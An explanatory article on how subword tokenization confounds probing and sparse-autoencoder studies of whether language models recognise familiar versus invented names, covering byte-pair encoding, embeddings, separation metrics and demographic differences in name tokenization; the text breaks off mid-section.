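# Tokenization confounds in probing experiments

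## Probes, sparse autoencoder features and subword tokens

Probing is a family of methods for finding what information a language model carries in its internal states. Researchers collect two kinds of input, record the numbers the model computes on each input, and test whether a simple classifier can sort the inputs by those numbers alone. Success suggests that the model represents whatever distinguishes the two kinds. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the two kinds match in every other respect, which is hard to achieve with names. Language models process text in fragments, and well-known names tend to split into different fragments from made-up names.

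*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses a typical set of inputs, including the names of 42 famous Polish athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and 42 invented ones similar to "Roman Lewandowicz". Each name goes into the same Polish prompt, which asks who the person is and requests a one-sentence answer. Suppose a classifier given only the model's internal activations for these 84 prompts separates the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly. Two explanations would predict this result. The activations may differ because Lewandowski's name appeared very often in training and Lewandowicz's never did. Or the invented names may be split into unusual sequences of subword tokens, and the classifier may be detecting those sequences. It would then work just as well on a model that had never connected any name with any person.

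### How text becomes tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, or characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only the sequence of tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. Developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, commonly by byte-pair merging, which gives frequent strings their own tokens.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) illustrates the effect with the first names Emily and Emilee. A tokenizer may keep Emily as one token but split Emilee, a rare spelling, into Emi and lee, so two names that look nearly the same to a human reader have no tokens in common. A tokenizer also splits an invented name when its vocabulary has no entry for it.

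Subword tokenizers don't always split words at morpheme boundaries. APT4, a tokenizer of the Bielik family of Polish models, keeps koń ("horse") whole but splits przekazać ("to pass on") into prz, ek, aza and ć. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) points out that this split breaks up both the prefix prze- and the base kaza-. In the paper's table of splits, kazać, pokazać and zakazać also end in aza and ć, so all four verbs share their last two tokens.

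Tokenizers split familiar names too, so a split name isn't necessarily obscure. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) shows the Eiffel Tower as five tokens (The, E, iff, el and Tower). Tokenization can confound a probing experiment when one class of names is split more often, or into rarer pieces, than the other.

The number of tokens in a name also depends on the tokenizer. The athletes' names in Brzezinka's set split into 2 to 8 tokens with the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models and 4 to 11 with that of the two larger ones. Even a single vocabulary usually allows the same characters to be split in more than one way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which can enter a model as one token or, if the experimenter forces the split, as "ta" and "ble".

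### Activations

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector of numbers, and this vector is the starting point at that token's position in the text. The model then passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update that each layer makes roughly as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

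Attention carries information between token positions. In models that generate text from left to right, it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The activation at a given token and layer is the token's own embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it. At the final token of przekazać, the computation begins with the embedding of ć, as it does for pokazać. Any information at that position that distinguishes the two words must come from earlier tokens through attention.

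In a model with 32 layers, a one-token name yields 32 activations and a three-token name yields 96. A probe needs one vector of fixed length per name, so the researcher has to pick a layer and a position. Researchers usually choose the final token of the name. *Token Erasure* explains why with the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. When a left-to-right model has processed only "Space", the phrase could still become "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so information about Seattle cannot appear until the model processes "Needle". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes activations at the final token. Brzezinka records activations at that position and at the last token of the whole prompt, several tokens later.

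Using the final token is reasonable, but it introduces a confound. "Emily" is a single token, while "Emilee" ends in the token "lee". An experiment on these two names therefore compares a vector that began as a whole name with one that began as a fragment, regardless of how familiar either name is.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that turns an activation h into a single number:

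score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation h, and w·h means the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the result. In logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability that the name belongs to a given class, such as the familiar class. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the researcher's labels for the activations, and leaves the language model unchanged.

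The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A linear probe can succeed only if the two classes lie on different sides of a flat boundary. This restriction is deliberate because, as Barez and colleagues note, a more elaborate probe may compute the property itself from partial information in the activation, in which case its success reveals little about the model.

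Even a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training names, including a random one, when it has far more weights than examples. This is true of a probe on 84 names, since even the smallest Bielik model has activations of 1,536 numbers. Researchers therefore score each name with a probe that was not trained on it. Brzezinka uses five-fold cross-validation, splitting the names into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. He fits a separate probe for every layer and penalizes large weights.

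### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Its job is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, typically several times larger than the number of entries in the activation. Those directions are its features. For the feature with index j, the encoder computes

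a_j = w_j·h + b_j

and then applies a threshold θ_j. If a_j exceeds the threshold, the feature is active and keeps the value a_j. Otherwise its value is zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that value, adds up the results together with a constant vector, and so arrives at an approximation of h. Training penalises two things, the error of the approximation and the number of active features. Ferrando and colleagues use autoencoders of this thresholded type from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. Other designs drop the individual thresholds and simply keep the largest few values.

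Up to the threshold, an SAE feature is computed with the same formula as a linear probe, but its weights are learned differently. A probe is trained on labelled names solely to separate them. An SAE feature is learned without labels, by reconstructing activations on large amounts of ordinary text, so it exists before anyone compiles a list of athletes. The researcher uses labels only afterwards, running the two classes through the model, counting how often each feature fires on each class, and keeping the feature that separates them best. Ferrando and colleagues found their features for known and unknown entities this way.

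Training a sparse autoencoder without labels does not by itself protect the method from spelling confounds. Nothing in the training objective favors features for concepts over features for word fragments, and Barez and colleagues list both lexical and semantic patterns among the things features respond to. A feature for rare word endings would help reconstruct activations. If it also happened to fire on invented names but not on familiar ones, a search through thousands of candidate features would probably find it.

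### Two measures of separation

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. To compute it, one forms every possible pair with one name from each class:

AUROC = (pairs in which the class A name scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. With 42 names in each class, there are 1,764 pairs containing one name from each. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the constant b in a probe doesn't affect it, and it requires no cut-off. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so even pure noise scores slightly above 0.5 on average.

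Any number attached to a name can serve as the score, including its token count. For example, three familiar names might have 2, 2 and 3 tokens, and three invented ones 3, 4 and 5. The invented name is longer in eight of the nine possible pairs of a familiar and an invented name, and the ninth is a tie. Counting the tie as half gives 8.5/9, or about 0.94. A classifier could therefore separate these six names nearly perfectly using token count alone, without any activations.

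SAE features switch on and off, which suggests a simpler measure. Ferrando and colleagues count the share of names in each class on which a feature is active and subtract:

separation score = share of class A on which the feature fires − share of class B on which it fires

A feature that fires on 45 of 50 invented names and 5 of 50 familiar ones has a separation score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a feature that fires on every name or on none scores 0. An intermediate score such as 0.5 is ambiguous because the feature could fire on half of the invented names and none of the familiar ones, or on all of the invented names and half of the familiar ones.

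If we record only whether a feature fires, and not how strongly, then AUROC = 0.5 + (separation score)/2. The feature in the example has a separation score of 0.8, so its AUROC is 0.9.

### Confounds, and three different claims

A confound is a difference between two classes, other than the one under study, that could by itself explain their separation. Barez and colleagues mention a standard case from linguistics, where a probe for parts of speech may respond to word frequency instead, because the two correlate. In a tokenization confound, the classes also differ in how they split into tokens. Brzezinka identifies this risk for invented entities, where a rare string can produce unusual activations because its tokens are rare, regardless of what the model has learned about the person.

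A small calculation shows why training cannot sort this out. Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts, h = c·u + t·v + the rest. Let c be 1 for familiar names and 0 for invented ones, and let t be 1 for names made of common tokens and 0 for names that end in a rare fragment. The vectors u and v are the directions in which the model would write these two facts. The probe's score is then

w·h + b = c(w·u) + t(w·v) + the rest

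If every familiar name in the data consists of common tokens and every invented name ends in a rare fragment, c equals t throughout, and the score depends only on the sum of w·u and w·v. The data therefore cannot be used to choose between a probe along u and a probe along v. If u is zero, the model does not represent familiarity, but a probe along v still separates the classes. It also separates them on new names that split the same way.

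A near-perfect score can thus be used to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the classes are separable, meaning that some probe or feature ranks activations from one of these two lists above those from the other. AUROC and the separation score measure only this separability.

A stronger claim is that the activation encodes the concept. What that means takes some care to state. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a framework for auditing benchmarks, define encoding through mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A representation encodes a property, on their definition, if the mutual information between the two exceeds some positive amount. For the present problem this is too generous. Where token count predicts familiarity, an activation that carried only token count would have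 positive mutual information with familiarity and would qualify. A stricter test asks whether the activation still varies with familiarity among names that split alike, with the same token count and final tokens that are about equally common. (One cannot go further and hold the exact tokens fixed, since that leaves only a single name.)

A failed probe does not refute encoding either. Su and Zhang give the example of a representation that holds only the square of a number. It carries much information about the number, but no readout can recover the number's sign.

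The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept, for example when it declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar person. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) states that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. Su and Zhang prove this with a toy model whose representation holds two independent quantities. The model's output depends on only one of them, yet a probe can read the other without error.

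Only an intervention can provide evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher removes the component along the probe's direction w from each activation and checks whether the model's answers change. If they stay the same, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If they change, the model depends on something along w, but in the calculation above this could as easily be v, the direction for common and rare tokens, as u.

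## Why familiar and invented names are split differently

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the merging procedure behind most current vocabularies, began as a data-compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German training text, 21 were names.

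### Byte-pair encoding on a corpus of four names

The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a number of rounds the developer sets in advance.

Suppose the corpus contains only Emily (10 times), Emma (5), Kelly (3) and Emil (2). The starting vocabulary is the eight characters in these names. The pair E-m occurs 17 times, more than any other, so Em becomes the first new token. Four rounds go as follows:

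| Round | New token | Count of the pair | Emily | Emil | Emma | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | E m i l y | E m i l | E m m a | K e l l y |
| 1 | Em | 17 | Em i l y | Em i l | Em m a | K e l l y |
| 2 | ly | 13 | Em i ly | Em i l | Em m a | K e l ly |
| 3 | Emi | 12 | Emi ly | Emi l | Em m a | K e l ly |
| 4 | Emily | 10 | Emily | Emi l | Em m a | K e l ly |

To process new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the learned merges in order. Emilee, which is not in the corpus, becomes Emi, l, e and e. Its last letters stay separate because they did not appear together often enough in the corpus to be merged, not because the tokenizer detects that the name is unusual. Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of merges, so their fragments are longer, but they arise in the same way.

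Every merged token is a string that occurred in the tokenizer's training corpus, so a frequent name may become a single token, but a string that never occurred there cannot. Brzezinka encountered this limit with Polish cities, a few of which are single tokens, so no invented place name could match their token count.

Even in the toy corpus, how a name is split depends on the letter sequences it shares with other names as well as on its own frequency. Emma occurs more often than Emil but splits into more pieces, because Emil shares its opening letters with the very frequent Emily. Shared sequences can also reduce the number of tokens in an invented name. "Emelly" would become Em, e, l and ly, so it would have the same number of tokens as Kelly and the same final token.

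Sennrich and colleagues also barred merges across word boundaries, so a full name has at least one token per word, however famous the person is. The count for "Robert" includes every Robert in the corpus, so the footballer's fame affects the split of "Robert Lewandowski" only by making each word more frequent.

### What can differ between two lists of names

Token count is the easiest difference to measure, but words with the same count can still differ greatly in their final token. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o's tokenizer, which splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" into "g" and "listen". The final token of "glitter" is a fragment that never stands alone in English, while that of "glisten" is a common verb.

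The final token's identity and corpus frequency can also vary separately. If forty invented surnames share a suffix, a probe can succeed by detecting that one token. If every surname ends in a different fragment, the endings may have only their rarity in common. The first token can differ too if the first name is invented, because such a name is likely to start with a fragment. If an invented person is called Robert, the name usually starts with a whole-word token, as a famous Robert's does, and any difference begins at the surname.

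Formatting alone can create a token difference. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) note in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* that this space marks the token as the start of a word. "Emily" at the start of a text and "Emily" after a space can therefore be different vocabulary entries, and "emily" or "EMILY" may have no entry at all. Nayeem and Rafiei counted the first names that are single tokens in at least one of eight combinations of casing and leading space, then counted those that are single tokens when capitalized and preceded by a space, as in mid-sentence. For GPT-5's tokenizer, the number fell from 13,575 to 6,769. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 4,998 to zero, which is low enough to suggest a problem with how the check handled spaces. A researcher who puts one class of names at the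 start of the prompt and the other in the middle could get different tokens even if the names were identical.

### Which first names are single tokens

Nayeem and Rafiei's main survey covers 497,583 first names, drawn mostly from Florida's voter rolls, and 12 models, which use eight distinct tokenizers between them. Only 23,095 of the names, under 5 percent, are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all of them. The Aya model's vocabulary contains the most, 20,020. Most real first names are therefore split into several tokens, just as invented ones are. The exceptions are a small set of very common names, which are probably overrepresented in a list of celebrities.

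Nayeem and Rafiei fitted a logistic model to 7,469 relatively common names with clear demographic associations to see what predicts whether a name is a single token in at least one tokenizer. A rise of one standard deviation in log frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, while a rise of one standard deviation in length multiplied them by 0.51. After adjustment for frequency and length, names associated with men still had 3.36 times the odds of names associated with women. Names associated with Black and Hispanic voters had 0.42 and 0.47 times the odds of names associated with non-Hispanic white voters. Before adjustment, 64.8 percent of white men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 percent of Black women's names.

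Demographic differences between the name lists can also confound a probing experiment. If the familiar class consists largely of white male politicians and the unfamiliar class is balanced by sex and ethnicity, the first names in the two classes will differ in tokenization even if every name is ordinary.

Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether the difference can be detected in the model's internal activations. They assembled 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair are closely matched on frequency, length and demographic association, but one is a single token in all three models they studied and the other is two or three tokens. They used half of the pairs to choose their measurements, then took those measurements on the other half. Each prompt gave the same evidence about an applicant or a patient and ended "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". At an intermediate layer, they converted the activation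 into probabilities for a few adjectives, such as "competent" and "unreliable", and combined these into a weighted score.

The single-token names scored higher on average in all four settings: fellowships, hiring, lending and clinical assessment, where a higher score means greater concern about the patient. The average gaps ran from 0.051 to 0.131, but they came almost entirely from one model. On fellowships, for example, the gap was 0.366 in Qwen3-4B, 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 in Ministral-3B. By the output, the gaps for hiring and clinical assessment had reversed. In an extension to eight models, the intermediate gap was positive in 23 of 32 combinations of model and setting.

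These results make it hard to assume that the model compensates for differences in splitting within its first few layers, but they don't establish that the splitting causes the gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei treat tokenization as a predictor and make no causal claim, because they matched the names on frequency in the voter data, and for most models only the developers can count how often each name appeared in the training text. In their last experiment, they pushed activations along the adjective directions, which shifted the models' later choices. This shows that those directions affect the output, but it doesn't test the effect of tokenization.

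### Ways of constructing the unfamiliar class

An experimenter who needs unfamiliar names has several ways to get them, and they leave different traces in the tokens.

Misspelling a famous name keeps its length and general look but often breaks up any long tokens it had. It also doesn't reliably make the name unfamiliar. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions about entities under different names taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages, such as "Stan Covaleski", a common misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. Spelling errors like this generally flipped answers between right and wrong less often than aliases and abbreviations did, but more often than small changes to accents or punctuation. A class of misspelled names can therefore be tokenized very differently from the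 real names while remaining partly familiar.

An odd spelling also doesn't prove that a name is invented. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, mineral, bacterium or syndrome, such as the surname Adomite and the mineral adamite. Models asked to find the human names in short texts had 20 to 40 percent lower recall for these names than for common ones. A probe that separates names like these from famous ones may be detecting whether the model recognizes the string as a person's name at all.

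Inventing names gives the experimenter more control over unfamiliarity, and researchers increasingly use a language model to do it. One part of *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, generates names of nonexistent businesses, events and products this way. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used a Gemma model to replace real names with invented ones of similar background, for example giving an Australian cyclist another Australian-sounding name. They then counted how often samples of both kinds appeared in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models they probed. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones.

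This check shows that the invented names are rare, as an experiment on familiarity requires, but not that they split into tokens like the real ones, and their rarity makes that less likely. Srinivas and colleagues applied their probe to the last subword token of the name, where a difference in endings would have the most direct effect, and reached an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. The probe did worst on people and places, the group whose invented names appeared most often in the Pile. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that those occurrences made the labels less reliable. But invented names that also occur in real text probably consist of more ordinary words, so a probe that detected rare tokens would also do worst on this group.

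Checking that invented names don't belong to real people can widen the tokenization gap between familiar and invented names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests how well models recognize individual people and sets a floor for its scores using fictional researchers, founders and medalists whose names return nothing in a web search. The method works well for that purpose, since models earned recognition scores of 0.02 or less on these people. In a probing experiment, the same filter would be a problem because the names that pass are disproportionately odd. A common first name combined with a common surname nearly always belongs to somebody, so the filter removes most such names.

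Recombining existing words largely avoids rare fragments. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used two kinds of recombination to produce more than 60,000 nonexistent concepts, mostly technical terms and events. It made terms by blending parts of words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" yielded "entermolecule", and entities by rearranging whole words and phrases from existing names, as in "Battle for Wagner". It discarded anything with an exact match in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. A blended word is a new string that a tokenizer has to assemble from pieces, whereas "Battle for Wagner" is also absent from the corpus but contains only words that appeared many times in the tokenizer's training data.

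Invented names for people can be made by pairing an ordinary first name with an ordinary surname. The difference in token count between familiar and invented names may then vanish or even reverse, since "Arnold Schwarzenegger" is likely to have more tokens than an invented "Arnold Fisher". But it is hard to justify labelling such a name unfamiliar, because real people called Arnold Fisher surely exist, and the experimenter has to argue that the model knows nothing in particular about any of them.

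Pseudoword generators come from psycholinguistics, where experimenters need strings that look like words but mean nothing. The best known, Wuggy, takes a real word and produces a lookalike. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used it to turn "sending" into "monding", keeping the length and the frequencies of neighbouring syllables the same. Matching the spelling this way doesn't control how a tokenizer splits the pseudoword. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits one Italian pseudoword from Wuggy, *mesetta*, into "mes" and "etta", which happens to isolate a real diminutive suffix, but splits another, *silargloipe*, into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe".

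One reason for the mismatch is that Wuggy controls only short sequences of sounds. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) points out that it controls the statistics of two-sound sequences but not of three-sound ones. Even on two-sound sequences, the real word was better formed than the invented one in 58.1 percent of 17,706 pairs. Tokens are often three or more letters long, so Wuggy doesn't control much of what determines a split. Wuggy also fails on some words. When it does, *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of sentence pairs, uses a random string of letters instead, which puts two kinds of invented item in one class. Random letters would tend to break into much smaller pieces than a pronounceable pseudoword.

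Bunzeck and Zarrieß's results also show that a difference in token count can bias a measurement in an unexpected direction. They tested whether models find real words less surprising than Wuggy's pseudowords when only a space precedes them. Models that read single characters were right on 97 to 99 percent of frequent words. The best subword model was right on 87.8 percent, and one subword GPT-2 fell below chance. This may be partly because the measure averages surprise over a word's tokens. If a real word is one token with a surprise of 12, and a pseudoword has three tokens with surprises of 14, 8 and 5, the pseudoword averages 9 and looks less surprising than the real word.

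Researchers can avoid inventing names by using entities that became known only after the model's training data ends. How these names split depends on the kind of entity. A new politician probably has an ordinary name that splits in an ordinary way, while a new drug or company often has a coined name, which the tokenizer breaks up like any other new string. The set of entities has to be rebuilt for each model because training cutoffs differ. Many newly famous people also appeared in older text before they were famous, so the model may have seen their names in training.

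### Corpus frequency as a common cause

Carefully constructing invented names can make them split more like familiar ones, but even among real names, tokenization is linked to how much a model has learned about the person. Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings their own tokens, and models learn more about people whom their training text mentions often. Both depend on corpus frequency, so how a name splits will predict how much a model has learned about the person even if neither affects the other.

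A small example shows how strong such a link can be. Suppose that 100 of 200 real names are frequent in the training text and 100 are rare, and that 60 of the frequent names and 10 of the rare ones are single tokens. Suppose also that the model has learned about the people with 80 of the frequent names and 10 of the rare ones, and that within each group this is independent of whether the name is a single token. The model has then learned about the people with 49 of the 70 single-token names (70 percent), but only 41 of the 130 others (32 percent). Whether a name is a single token therefore predicts whether the model has learned about the person with an AUROC of 0.68. Among the frequent names alone it has no predictive value, because the model has learned about 80 percent of the people whether or not their names are single tokens.

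Nishida and colleagues found evidence for the link between frequency and knowledge. For models with public training data, they counted how often the text mentions an entity under any name and how often it uses the particular name in the question. Both counts correlated with correct answers. They then computed partial correlations, which measure how well each count predicts correct answers after removing the linear influence of the other. For Pythia-12B, these were 0.142 for mentions under any name and 0.074 for mentions under the particular name. When the question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, the partial correlation for the particular name dropped to −0.009. The correlations are weak, but across the models, total mentions were the more reliable predictor when questions used Wikipedia titles.

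A tokenizer's merges depend on a different count, the frequency of each word regardless of whom it refers to. The two counts usually rise together, which produces the confound, but not always. "Jack Back", a pseudonym of the DJ David Guetta, consists of two everyday English words. When prompted for the occupation of each name, Pythia-12B gave "DJ" for David Guetta but "actor" for Jack Back.

Fragmentation might also affect knowledge directly, by making facts about a person harder to learn or retrieve. Nishida and colleagues did not test this, but one of their results suggests that the effect on retrieval is modest. Dropping an accent or a full stop often changes a name's tokens, yet these small spelling changes altered fewer answers than any other category. Even without a direct effect, fragmentation and knowledge both depend on how frequent a name is. This shared dependence is present in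 any random sample of real names, so it also affects experiments that compare famous people with obscure real ones, even if they use no invented names.

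## How token count and rare endings become readable in activations

Activations carry information about how a name was split into tokens, so the link between the split and how much a model has learned about the person can affect a probe. At the final token, some of this information is present before the first layer runs.

### The embedding's share of the probe score

Adding up the updates of every layer so far gives the activation at the final token after layer L:

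h_L = e(final token) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here e(final token) is the token's embedding, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer ℓ at that position. Putting this sum into the formula for a linear probe divides the score in the same way:

score = w·e(final token) + w·(a_1 + m_1) + … + w·(a_L + m_L) + b

For a given probe, the first term, w·e, depends only on the name's last token, so it is the same for every name that ends in that token, famous or invented. Suppose w·e is 1.5 for the token Emily and −0.5 for the token lee, the layers add 0.2 in both cases, and b is −0.7. Emily then scores 1.0 and Emilee scores −1.0. The probe puts the names in different classes even though the layers added the same amount to both scores.

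The final token affects the activation through each layer's output as well as through its embedding, because each layer takes the running sum as its input. A layer can also add a vector that partly cancels the embedding. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that supplies the token's identity again at every layer, because a standard model looks it up only once and later layers can lose it.

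When the invented names end in many different tokens, some test names will have endings that no training name had. A probe can use the first term on those names only if the embeddings of rare tokens have something in common.

### What rare tokens have in common

Training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the text. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that the rarest tokens in their reference corpus would occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text, and the most common about 1.66 billion times. The embeddings of rare tokens therefore receive far less training, and influences that act on all embeddings alike affect them more.

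Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, is one such force. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which describes a method for finding tokens that a model has barely trained on, notes that weight decay pulls these tokens' input embeddings toward zero. Jaiswal and colleagues found that average embedding length rose steadily with token frequency in a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite pattern, with frequent tokens having shorter embeddings.

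A linear probe can't measure the length of a vector directly, but it can detect a difference in length if embeddings share an average component. Suppose the embeddings of common tokens average 1 along some direction, and weight decay has shrunk those of rare tokens to an average of 0.2. A probe along that direction then ranks common endings above rare ones, including endings that weren't in its training data. If rare embeddings are longer instead, reversing the probe's sign gives the same ranking.

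Frequency also appears to affect direction. *FRAGE* (2018) reports that rare and popular words occupy different regions of the embedding space, and that the nearest neighbours of a rare word are usually other rare words instead of words related in meaning. Later work examines output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each vocabulary entry as the next token. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a single direction in these vectors accounts for 86 to 92 percent of the variance in log token frequency in Llama models, 77 to 83 percent in Gemma and Qwen, and 75 to 78 percent in Pythia. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) finds a similar log-linear relationship and reports that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

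When a model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the frequency direction is already present in the first term of the probe score. For models with separate matrices, the output results are only indirect evidence about that term.

Similar spelling gives a probe another way to generalize. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. With GPT-J embeddings, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. Forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and the test data, and rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier to classify than frequent ones. A probe trained on Polish-looking endings such as "wicz" might therefore also respond to "icz". However, the classifiers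 were small neural networks, so the result doesn't establish that a linear probe could use the same information.

### Small differences in many dimensions

Each of these differences can be small. In the following constructed example, the mean values for familiar and invented names differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent activation dimensions. Within each class, the values in every dimension are normally distributed with the same spread.

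A single dimension is nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.58. A probe that adds up all 100 does much better. The differences between the class averages add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30, while the standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The combined difference is therefore 30/10 = 3 standard deviations. For two normal distributions with equal spread that lie d standard deviations apart,

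AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 3, this is about 0.98.

| Dimensions combined | Combined difference (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

This result depends heavily on the dimensions being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the combined difference would fall to 0.91 and the AUROC to 0.74. The example also assumes that the probe has ideal weights. If a researcher estimated the weights from the class averages of 42 names per class, the AUROC on new names would be roughly 0.96. If the activation also had 1,436 dimensions in which the classes did not differ, for a total of 1,536 as in the smallest Bielik model, errors in the estimated weights would lower the AUROC to about 0.76. A weak difference must therefore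 span much of the activation, or be stronger in some directions, before a probe trained on so few names can separate the classes nearly perfectly.

A probe can also detect a difference that makes up a tiny share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in activations in the middle layers of ten models. This happens because a few dimensions take extremely large values at certain tokens. A probe can give that direction almost no weight and use the rest. Plotting activations along their directions of greatest variance can therefore miss a difference that a probe finds easily.

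### Position and earlier fragments

Token count can enter the activation through the final token's position, even though it is not a property of the token itself. In a fixed prompt, that position equals the number of tokens before the name plus the name's token count. Models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, so the probe score has a second term, w·p(position), that depends on token count alone.

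Most current models use rotary position encoding instead, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens but adds no position vector to the activation. Attention can still make the count readable. Suppose that a start marker and four other tokens precede the name, and that one attention head averages equally over all positions up to the current one. The start marker contributes 1 along some direction, and every other token contributes 0. The head then outputs 1/7 (0.143) along that direction at the end of a two-token name, and 1/9 (0.111) at the end of a four-token name. The gap is small, but it depends only on the number of tokens.

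Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 to 3 percent, so the extreme activation values occur mainly there. If a researcher feeds such a model bare names without a start marker, the probe reads a one-token name at the first position and a longer name at a later one. It could then separate one-token names from longer ones by the extreme values alone.

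Attention also carries information from the earlier fragments of a name to its final token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traces this process in Llama-2-7B by splitting common words that normally form one token into two, then measuring how closely the activation at the second token, near the end of the network, resembles that of the unsplit word. The similarity varies even between splits with the same final token. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gives a cosine similarity of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gives 0.48.

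Copying the second layer's attention output from a successful split into a failed one with the same final token closed 53 percent of the gap between them. The same kind of intervention closed only 6.2 percent in ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. The layer's attention therefore contributes much more at the end of a split word than at the end of an ordinary phrase. The MLP then combines this contribution with the final token's embedding.

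Models need more layers to assemble words that are split into more tokens. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one. At a fixed early layer, a model may therefore have finished assembling a two-token word but not a four-token one, which gives a probe another way to detect token count.

A single direction in the early layers predicted whether the model would assemble a split word's pieces into a representation close to the word's unsplit form, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. The words were all real and common, so a probe can separate two lists of familiar words by how well the model has assembled their pieces. An invented name has no unsplit form to compare with, so the measurement doesn't carry over directly. Any similar direction for names would probably mix familiarity with tokenization, because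 a model gets more training at assembling sequences that occur often in its training text.

### Token count and demographics in first names

Experiments on older models show that differences associated with token count can persist through to a model's answers. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) collected up to 30 first names for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and token counts of one, two and three. This gave 686 names for BERT and 608 for RoBERTa and GPT-2, whose tokenizers split some names differently. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two, "N" and "ancy", in the others.

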